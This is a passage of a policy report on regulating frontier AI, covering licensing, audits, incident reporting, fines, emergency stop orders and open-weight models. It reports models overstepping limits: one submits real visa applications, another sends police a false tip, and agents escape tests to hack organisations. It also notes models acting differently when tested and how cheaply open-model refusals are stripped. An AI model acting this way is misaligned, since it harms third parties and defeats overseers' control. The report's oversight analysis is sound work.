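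Delays can be measured by the time from application to decision and by how often officials pause a review to ask for more information. A 90-day review would use up roughly half of the lead that closed models have over open ones in hacking. The loss would be smaller if developers of open models depend on distilling the new model, because they would have to wait as well. A deadline would help if the law specified what happens when officials miss it. A short extension with written reasons would be better than automatic approval, which turns the licence into a waiting period, or automatic refusal, which lets officials reject a model without giving a reason.

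Companies might also release models abroad first, or customers might switch to foreign models. The senators reported that the share price of a Chinese laboratory under American trade restrictions roughly doubled after June 12, but share prices rise for many reasons, and an order book would be better evidence. They also mentioned that after OpenAI's models broke into a company, it used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help. The developers' own safeguards caused those refusals, though the senators feared that secretive reviews would make American firms even more cautious. A regulator could track where developers launch first and ask departing customers why they left.

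A licensing system can also fail by approving everything. If a regulator goes years without refusing an application or attaching a serious condition to an approval, the applications may all have been sound, or its reviewers may have stopped checking them carefully. The regulator could find out by submitting a model under a developer's name, with a hidden fault it already knows about, and seeing whether the reviewers catch it.

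## Checking that a developer complies

The large laboratory from the earlier examples might claim that its new model will not help build a biological weapon. Officials can compare the claim with what the company has published, with incident reports and with what employees tell them. They can also demand internal records, test the model, send in auditors or station evaluators inside the company. The deeper methods let officials rely less on the company's word, but they require more access and far more expert staff.

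### Published documents

California relies mainly on what companies disclose. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this "trust but verify" in their report of that name for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies the power to check. Legislators risked locking in bad rules if they passed a strict law too early, and leaving people exposed if they passed one too late. Disclosure would at least produce evidence for better rules.

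A year after SB 53 passed, California had made more progress in trusting developers than in checking their compliance. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues listed basic choices the state still had to make, including how detailed a safety framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The state also needed more capacity to evaluate models and had to ensure that it received enough information about serious incidents. One year is too short to show whether the law has made any model safer.

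Outsiders can at least compare companies' documents. Stelling and colleagues did this for the twelve frameworks discussed earlier. They scored each company on each criterion, giving 780 scores in all, and supported each score with a quotation and their reasoning so that others could check it. The median company scored 18% overall. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

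| Part of the framework | Median score | With best existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow methods from older industries but mostly have not. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some had also weakened their commitments in later versions, and without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether a change was justified. One of the study's authors, Siméon Campos, had helped write the standard used for scoring, but only a very different standard would raise the 18% to a good score.

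For the claim about biological weapons, a good document would define "help", describe the tests and state which results would lead the company to hold the model back. Readers could then judge whether the claim was clear enough to check, but they would not learn about any test that the company had run and left out.

### Incident reports

An incident report can reveal a failure that nobody thought to test for. In 2026, Anthropic was testing a model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It sent one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the department on 8 October, about five months after the first one.

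The next day, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on advanced AI, said that companies must disclose such incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) described this as a break with an approach that had been voluntary, at least in name. But it noted that officials had not made clear how they would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be.

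The events of the following week suggest that it had no legal force. At a meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, but it put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of building a reporting system. A day later, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. The agencies describe all ten as voluntary, including the ninth, which is to notify the government.

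Federal incident reporting therefore did not become mandatory in October 2026, although the task force called it mandatory. Companies may comply anyway, because they saw in June how quickly the government could take a competitor's models offline.

State law is binding but covers a narrower range of incidents than the federal guidance. As enacted, SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, and every event it counts as critical involves death, injury or catastrophic risk. Twenty unprocessed visa applications probably would not qualify. The federal guidance uses the term "control incident" for significant actions by an AI agent that break the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight, unless the operator or an attacker told the agent to take them.

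*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near-misses. Hoefer argues that investigators learn from an accident what failed once, but can use a collection of near-misses to find what repeatedly comes close to failing.

Companies can report only what they notice. In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened the two months it took Anthropic to detect the tip. Such a deadline also gives more time to a company that monitors its models poorly. A reporting law therefore needs to require monitoring as well. The federal practices include monitoring, but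 this is also voluntary.

Reporting candidly is also legally risky. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove. In mid-November, the task force advised agencies to limit liability for at least twelve months for companies that report, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This is a news item from Emergent, a software company, and it relies on one unnamed official. If the account is right, the government went from warnings to incentives in about five weeks. Some protection for the report itself makes sense, as long as it does not also excuse the harm.

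An incident report could disprove the developer's claim in a day, for example by showing that a user had tricked the model into explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen. But an absence of reports would prove little, because nobody might have tried, or the developer might not have noticed.

### Disclosures by employees

Employees can tell officials about things that officials would not know to ask about. A member of the laboratory's testing team might reveal that it had compared novices with and without the model three times and reported only the most reassuring result. The regulator can learn this without access to the company, but it needs a secure way for the employee to get in touch and someone on staff who understands the complaint.

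SB 53, as enacted, prohibits retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw the discarded results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

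Even a protected employee has a lot to lose by exposing their company's conduct. Only about five companies are at the frontier, so someone who falls out with one of them has few similar employers left, and they may also own shares in the company. Employees can also be mistaken, or see only part of a decision. A disclosure is best treated as a reason to demand records, and a regulator that cannot demand them may be unable to do much with it.

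### Demands for records

The European Union has had that power over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out how the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can step up an inquiry:

1. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on its models.
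2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if those documents are insufficient, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint experts from the panel and request access through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to correct what it finds.

A provider can be fined for refusing documents or access, or for supplying misleading information. Before it asks for access or corrections, the office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue, in which the provider explains its tests and safeguards. This could settle simple misunderstandings quickly, but it could also use up months if the provider has something to hide.

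Writing in May, before the powers applied, Christoph argued that the office's first choices would shape how it enforced the rules later. The office could send requests to every company that had signed the Code of Practice, which would make disclosure routine and expose gaps early, or it could wait for something to go wrong. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more, while companies that refused to sign, such as Meta, can expect more, and more detailed, requests. This is a sensible way to get companies to sign, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did, so some of the most capable developers may face the lightest routine checks.

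To check the laboratory's claim, the office could demand the results of all three comparisons and the plan the testers wrote beforehand. The plan would show whether the company had changed its pass mark after seeing the results. Records still have limits as evidence, and there are none for tests that nobody ran. The company also initially decides which documents answer a request, and it can send more than a small team can read.

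### Tests from outside

Testing a public chatbot is the easiest way to find out how a model behaves, because anyone with an account can do it. Outside testers may try tricks that the company's own staff have not considered. But with ordinary access they can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter, and the company may suspend their accounts for asking about pathogens.

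That difference is important for the laboratory's claim. A model that contains no useful information about weapons will remain fairly harmless after a thief steals the weights, but the theft would be a disaster if the model contains a great deal and a filter blocks the answers. To find out which is the case, testers need a version without the filter or the training that makes the model refuse.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. Developers who grant more access usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence the assessment's timing and scope and whether the result is published. Readers of a favourable assessment may not know whether the developer softened or withheld an unfavourable one.

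Tests can also differ from real use. A tester may have a week and a fixed list of questions, while an attacker may have a year and can combine the model with other software or another model. The company may update the model after the test, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Models may also behave differently when tested. A regulator can reduce some of these errors by testing the version customers get, without notice, and repeating the tests after every major change.

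### Audits with access to internal records

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside it has used the model, and because safety also depends on computer security and on who makes decisions. Auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would interview staff and would need secure access to the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing and meeting minutes.

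Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, makes them less reliant on the company's statements and covers risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
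- AAL-3 would leave auditors with still fewer assumptions to take on trust. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out any deception by the company that was large enough to matter.

The levels are useful because "audited" can otherwise mean anything from reading the company's own summary to working inside the company for months. They also show that a determined company could still deceive its auditors at the level recommended for the leading firms today. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would have more work if governments took this advice. That conflict of interest gives no reason to doubt the levels themselves, and the admission that the top two are out of reach makes it less likely that the paper is a sales pitch.

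An auditor who wanted to check the claim about biological weapons at something like AAL-2 would ask for:

- a version of the model without refusals or filters, to measure what it can do;
- the plans and full results of every comparison between novices, including abandoned ones;
- records of how the company filtered its training data, and samples of the biology texts that got through;
- a random sample of real conversations about biology, including some that the company's monitors had not flagged;
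- records of who could copy the weights, because a thief could train the refusals away;
- messages and minutes from the decision to release the model, and interviews with anyone who objected.

Much of this information is too sensitive to take off the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarise material that the company can't share directly. The board and, in some cases, the regulator would get the full report, while the public would get a shortened version.

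Even with all this evidence, a careful auditor could not confirm the laboratory's claim, because "will not help" covers every future user and every trick that someone may invent. The auditor could confirm the narrower claim that on a given date, with given safeguards, the model gave novices no measurable advantage on a given set of tasks. If the laboratory changed the safeguards, that conclusion would no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state such conditions and to expire automatically when they no longer hold.

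### Audits under the White House accord and the FRONTIER bill

By 31 December 2026, each of the six companies that signed the September accord is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan noted that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

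The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they are to apply, which is a little odd. Early audits could still be worthwhile if they examined the companies' current practices. How deep the audits go will depend on the access each company grants, and a signatory could keep its promise with an audit that went no further than AAL-1.

The industry may also write the standards. The accord's signatories may get permission to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, would decide. Companies know the technology best, and an industry body could revise its rules faster than Congress. But if the companies write the standards, choose the auditors and pay them, the public has little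 reason to trust a favourable audit.

The July FRONTIER text would let the government regulate independent verification organisations by licensing them. The new Under Secretary for AI Security would write rules on conflicts of interest, disclosure of funding and the minimum content of an assessment. An organisation that did poor work could lose its licence. Very large developers would still choose and pay their own assessors, so for licensing to work, assessors would have to care more about keeping their licence than about keeping a client.

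That wish would be strong in such a small market. If one organisation assessed all five leading developers for equal fees, losing a client would cost it a fifth of its income. If five organisations had one client each, losing that client could put an assessor out of business. Even an honest assessor might give way by accepting the company's definition of "help", or by agreeing that a troubling result needs further study after the launch.

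As remedies, Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the industry and its auditors. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. The simplest might be for developers to pay a fee to the regulator, which would then assign the auditor, so that a developer could no longer dismiss an auditor who found a fault.

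### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor usually arrives after the important decisions have been made. The SAFE AI draft would embed evaluators in AI companies, where they could follow decisions as people make them. American bank regulators have similarly long kept examiners in the offices of the largest banks. In the laboratory's case, an evaluator could watch the comparison between novices, see the first result and notice if someone then proposed an easier test. They could also learn about a powerful model that the company was using internally and did not plan to release.

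Embedding evaluators in a company requires deeper access than any other method: a desk, an account on the company's systems, a seat in safety meetings and freedom to report without the company's approval. It also creates a security risk, because each evaluator with access to the model is another person a spy could bribe or threaten. Evaluators may also gradually lose their independence, because they eat lunch with the people they supervise, depend on them for explanations and may hope for a job with them later. Moving evaluators to another company every year or two would help, though each new team would need months to learn how the company works.

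Placing ten evaluators at each of the five largest companies would take only 50 people. But if falling costs let many more developers reach a dangerous level of capability, regulators will have to reserve permanent teams for a few of them and rely on records and tests for the rest.

### Staff and independence

Even 50 suitable people are hard to find because the companies want to hire them too. Christoph described the EU unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be little more than two people per model on the earlier forecast of roughly 70 new models a year above the EU's threshold, and there would probably be many more models by 2030.

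The FRONTIER bill may create a similar shortage in Washington. Its July text requires the new Under Secretary to write the main regulations and licensing rules within 180 days, and to review safety frameworks, incident reports and assessments as they arrive. It authorises no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire technical experts at higher salaries. The earlier Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the government's existing AI centre and given the centre that hiring power. An understaffed office would receive the documents but could not question them, and companies would soon notice the lack of scrutiny.

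Officials also need independence from politicians. The existing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A White House has good reasons to want the testers' findings, but it might also want a friendly company's model to pass or a critic's to fail. The testers would then have to defend their result to people who could influence their careers.

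A regulator short of staff can investigate a few randomly chosen claims thoroughly each year instead of skimming every document. If it checked one in ten of a company's safety claims down to the raw data, and each investigation found any fault, a company that made 30 false claims would have about a 4% chance of escaping detection. A company that made only one would have a 90% chance, so the regulator should always check claims where a single failure could kill many people, including any about biological weapons.

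## Fines, stop orders and liability

When an audit or an incident report shows that a developer has broken the rules, the regulator can ask for a correction, impose a fine, take the model off the market or refer the case to a prosecutor. Victims can also sue. These measures all work best against a company with a known address and assets. Even such a company may find it profitable to break a rule.

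### The range of penalties

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the European Commission's AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" about how a provider meets its duties. If these don't settle its concerns, the office can use the powers of inquiry and correction described earlier. In serious cases it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

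| Sanction | EU AI Act | FRONTIER bill, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The Commission can require it | A court can order it |
| Fine | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for failing to register |
| Stop order | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Suspension or restriction for up to 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time |
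| Fine for defying a stop order | Same maximum as above | Up to $10 million per violation per day |
| Criminal charge | None for model providers | For wilful breach of an emergency order |
| Damages to victims | Under other laws | Under other laws |

The two EU maximums, €15 million and 3% of turnover, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum is €15 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 million could be fined more than a third of its annual revenue.

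Under the U.S. House bill, each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a violation that lasts 60 days could cost $60 million. State attorneys general could sue as well as the federal government, though a federal lawsuit would suspend theirs. The penalty for failing to register is much smaller, at $3.65 million a year, and a company in the bill's upper tiers could treat it as a small fee for hiding its owners.

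### Whether a fine outweighs the gain

An invented company shows how far fines can deter. It has a yearly revenue of $10 billion and a new model that would bring in 20% of that. The law requires it to wait 60 days before release. If it releases the model at once, it earns 60 days of extra income:

$10 billion × 20% × 60 ÷ 365 = $329 million

The largest fine the EU could impose on this company is $300 million. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most $150 million, so the company gains about $179 million on average. It would gain slightly even if it were certain to pay the maximum.

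These numbers are illustrative, and the gain is revenue rather than profit. But even if running the model used up half of that revenue, the company would still gain $164 million, a little more than the expected fine. The company's size doesn't affect this comparison, because the fine and the gain both rise with revenue, but the length of the delay does. On the original assumptions, the expected fine outweighs the gain only if the delay is shorter than about 27 days.

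Lawmakers could raise the maximum fine, which would have to reach 6.6% of turnover to cancel the gain at a 50% chance of detection. The AI Act already allows fines of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices such as social scoring, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act enforcement begins, reshaping startup compliance landscape*. A 7% maximum here would bring the expected fine to $350 million.

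Fast growth weakens the EU fine further, because Article 101 of the Act bases the maximum on turnover in the preceding financial year. If a company's revenue has doubled since then, the maximum is 1.5% of its current revenue.

The chance of detection depends on the breach. Anyone can see that a company has launched a model too early, but few outsiders would notice that it had skipped a test or used a model internally before it was allowed to. The AI Office had 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety before its powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A 50% chance of detection may be too high an estimate for hidden breaches.

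A different weakness of fixed daily fines is that they matter less as companies grow. The invented company's new model earns $5.5 million a day, far more than the $1 million penalty for a single violation. The $10 million penalty for defying an emergency order would stop this company, but perhaps not a larger one. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, and a model that brought in a fifth of that would earn $18 million a day. At that size, the threat of criminal charges probably matters more than the fines, especially if prosecutors can charge executives personally.

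### Why withdrawal can deter more

Withdrawing a model from the market takes away the income that made the breach worthwhile. If a regulator caught the invented company and kept its new model off every market for 120 days, the company would lose $658 million. At a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss is $329 million, which equals the gain from the breach. A longer withdrawal would make the breach unprofitable on average, however much the model earned, because the company loses as much from each day off the market as it gained from each day of early release.

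The Commission can remove a model only from Europe. If Europe supplied a quarter of the new model's income, a year's withdrawal would cost the company $500 million, or $250 million after allowing for the chance of detection. Adding the expected fine brings the total to $400 million, which is more than the gain.

The threat of a stop order has to be believable. A regulator may hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals and businesses depend on. The order also has to come quickly. Developers replace their leading models every few months, so an order issued a year after the breach may remove a product that few customers still use.

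None of this works on a builder with no known identity or assets. If the members of the small group in the earlier comparison own $20,000 between them and the authorities have a 1% chance of identifying them, the expected fine is at most $200. Raising the legal maximum from €15 million to €15 billion would not change that, because nobody can collect more than the group has. The group also has no sales to lose, so the threat of withdrawal would not deter it. Prison can deter people without money, but only if the police can find them.

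### Damages for victims

Unlike fines, which go to the government, damages go to the people harmed, who can sue without waiting for a regulator. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Both can be difficult to prove with AI. If a criminal uses a model to disable a hospital's computers, the developer can blame the criminal, or argue that an open-weight model would have given the same help. The hospital would need the developer's internal test results to rebut these arguments, and it may not know which ones to ask for.

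Several drafts in Congress would make such cases easier. Senator Dick Durbin's *S. 2937* (2025) has separate sections on the liability of developers and of deployers (the businesses that put a model to use), and a title on unconscionable limits to liability. A discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would give both groups a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes this as a move towards product liability, the law on defective goods. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat proposed another draft in October to help people sue AI developers.

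Europe is further along, with a 2024 directive that makes software, including AI, subject to product liability. A victim has to prove that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company hacked by an AI agent would have to rely on other law.

Liability matters most where officials cannot stop a release. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would have the government evaluate models before release, but the evaluators could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore regarded liability for severe harms as the backstop, provided the law gave companies no blanket exemption.

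Under the July FRONTIER text, a licensed independent verification organisation could not be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious physical injury. The victim would have to prove this with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Without some protection, few organisations might accept work in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But the developer already chooses and pays its assessor, and this immunity would remove one of the assessor's reasons to be careful.

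Even a large developer could not pay for the worst disasters. If a company has $20 billion in assets and its model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. The company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is $200 million, or 2% of the expected harm. It therefore has too little financial reason to prevent the disaster. Governments could require insurance, as many do for drivers, but insurers also have limited funds and would have almost no past cases to base prices on.

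### How an emergency order would work

Damages come after the harm, and a fine may come long after the breach. For urgent dangers, the July FRONTIER text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The danger would have to be an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. The procedure has four main steps:

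1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary has to justify the order and share the information behind it.
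3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary has to make a written finding and issue a final order. This lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which has to set a timetable within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

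Without renewal, the two orders could last 135 days. The invented company would lose about $740 million in income from its new model over that time. It could apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

The Secretary could issue a narrow order, such as one that suspends a single use of a model or restricts it only until the developer adds a particular safeguard. The company must still be able to carry out the order, unlike the June export controls, which barred only foreign nationals but led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone.

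An order would also apply to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act together with them. It would not bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights a month earlier and worked alone, even though it covers the model.

### The first European cases

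In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies by 1 August, the day before its enforcement powers began (ARY News, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026).

Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to an October Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, did not name the recipients but said the first requests had gone to providers of the world's most advanced models. The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor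 the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. At a special meeting on 9 October, the Act's panel of scientific experts discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU.

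The main legal dispute is over whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that both incidents happened during tests. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into a real company is acting outside the laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape does not fit that definition well.

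The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On this reading, the breach would be the company's poor preparation for the test. The word "development" would mean little if the exclusion covered everything a company did before launch, although a court could still read the word as covering only models that the company later sells. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that two OpenAI models powered the agent that compromised Hugging Face. If either was already on sale in Europe at the time, the exclusion would be harder to apply to it.

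If the Commission wins, and Anthropic's revenue in the second half of 2026 only matched the first half, a fine based on that year could reach about $980 million, or roughly nine days of the company's third-quarter spending on compute. The Commission might also hesitate for political reasons. After it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

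### Stopping a model too readily or too late

An official with the power to stop a model could use it against a company that had criticised the government, or to help a competitor. To guard against this, the FRONTIER text would require the Secretary to give reasons for an order, state what would end it and send a copy to Congress within three days. A second provisional order against the same activity would need materially different facts. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the procedure would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official might still get around that by giving a different reason, such as export control.

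The protections are weakest while an order is provisional. The Secretary must consult the department's AI security official but can overrule that person, and can choose the officer who runs the hearing. Courts generally cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. The Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones. A provisional order as short as the June controls on Anthropic could end before the hearing decision was due, without any judge having reviewed it.

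Yet the same power might come too late. *Congress moves at tech pace*, the LessWrong post on the bill, complained that the government could "see a lot, but still only act on large events". Developers would have to report a loss of control even if it hurt nobody, but an emergency order would require a risk that meets the bill's definition of catastrophic. The break-in at Hugging Face probably would not have met that definition. The Commission has a lower threshold for acting, but five months after the companies disclosed the incidents, it still had not opened a formal investigation.

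The evidence needed to justify a stop order should depend on the size of the possible harm. A mistaken 45-day stop would cost the invented company about $247 million in revenue. To be worth that cost, an order would need about a 25% chance of preventing $1 billion in damage, or a 0.25% chance of preventing a $100 billion disaster. This calculation leaves out the deaths an order might prevent and the losses it might cause customers, and no official could estimate such chances precisely. But it suggests that a single standard of proof would be too strict for the worst dangers or too loose for smaller ones.

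Faster court review would reduce the risk of abuse with little loss of safety. A judge could review a provisional order within ten days while it remained in force, so the danger would not grow in the meantime. The Secretary would also need a milder power to act sooner in cases like Hugging Face, such as suspending one kind of test until the developer showed that its containment worked. The Senate negotiators' draft would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court, though Stan reported in September that the negotiators had not settled how much power officials should have.

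## Rules for models that anyone can download

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours in June because both ran on computers it controlled. If it had published the models' weights, it could have done little more than close its own download page. Anyone with a copy could have kept running it, altered it and shared it.

A regulator's best opportunity to act on an open-weight model is before the weights are published. Afterwards, an unknown number of people will have copies, and most of them will be doing nothing wrong.

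### How easily people remove safeguards

Removing a model's refusals is cheap. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment that cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to about 1% for less than $200. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that free software has since automated the work, which can take a few minutes on a $400 laptop. Larger models are harder to alter, and some altered models perform worse than the originals, but none of the leading open models seems to be immune. *TamperBench* (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 of these models, including some with added defences, and all 21 could be altered, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

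In May 2026, NPR reported that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models altered with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers every technique. It counts 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies published on the site between January 2024 and early March 2026. Most of the copies were compressed to run on ordinary computers. New originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after the automated software appeared. 10a Labs had an AI model sort the entries without a human check, so its totals are approximate. Neither NPR's count nor 10a Labs' shows how many people use these models.

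Altered models answer dangerous questions more often than unmodified ones. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found that unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2% of unsafe requests and altered models with 74.1%, according to 10a Labs. In April, NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre supported by the Department of Homeland Security, let members of Congress question altered models. Representative Andrew Garbarino asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. A demonstration like this can't show whether the advice would work.

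### Testing before release

An official deciding whether a developer may publish a model's weights should assume that someone will remove the model's refusals, and judge the model without them. Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, wants developers of frontier open-weight models to try removing their own safeguards and publish the results. If the safeguards can be removed and the model is highly capable, he would accept only a controlled release or none. He knew of no developer that had published such a test for a major open release. OpenAI came close in 2025, when it fine-tuned its gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking and published the results.

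The test should measure what the model adds to other sources. Hadley's group compared 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, with what a competent person could find by searching the web. Fifteen of the models went beyond the search results in at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Nearly all of these models still had their safeguards.

A regulator also needs to compare a new model with those people can already download. Suppose novices complete 20% of a set of tasks using web searches, 38% with the best existing open model and 40% with the new one. Blocking the new model would achieve little, because novices could use the older one. But if the rule allows each release to add two percentage points, ten releases could raise the score from 38% to 58% without any single one looking dangerous. The rule therefore needs a fixed ceiling as well as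 a comparison. The ceiling should leave some margin, because people will keep improving the model after its release, and withdrawing approval would not remove the copies already downloaded.

### Delayed and partial release

A developer can offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment of the hosted version on 23 July. On average, the model reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write code that exploits software flaws. The assessment came out four days before the weights, but neither agency had any authority over Moonshot.

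Eleven days is long enough for a first test but too short for hospitals to fix their software. Open models already trail closed ones by about half a year in hacking ability, so delaying their release by another three months would give defenders about nine months instead of six. The delay would have to apply to the developers of all the strongest open models, because if only one country's companies waited, users could download a competitor's model in the meantime.

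Limiting downloads to approved users is hard to maintain. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. A developer could instead publish a version that lacks a particular dangerous ability. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that confines such an ability to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep the full model for trusted users.

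### Duties on people who modify models

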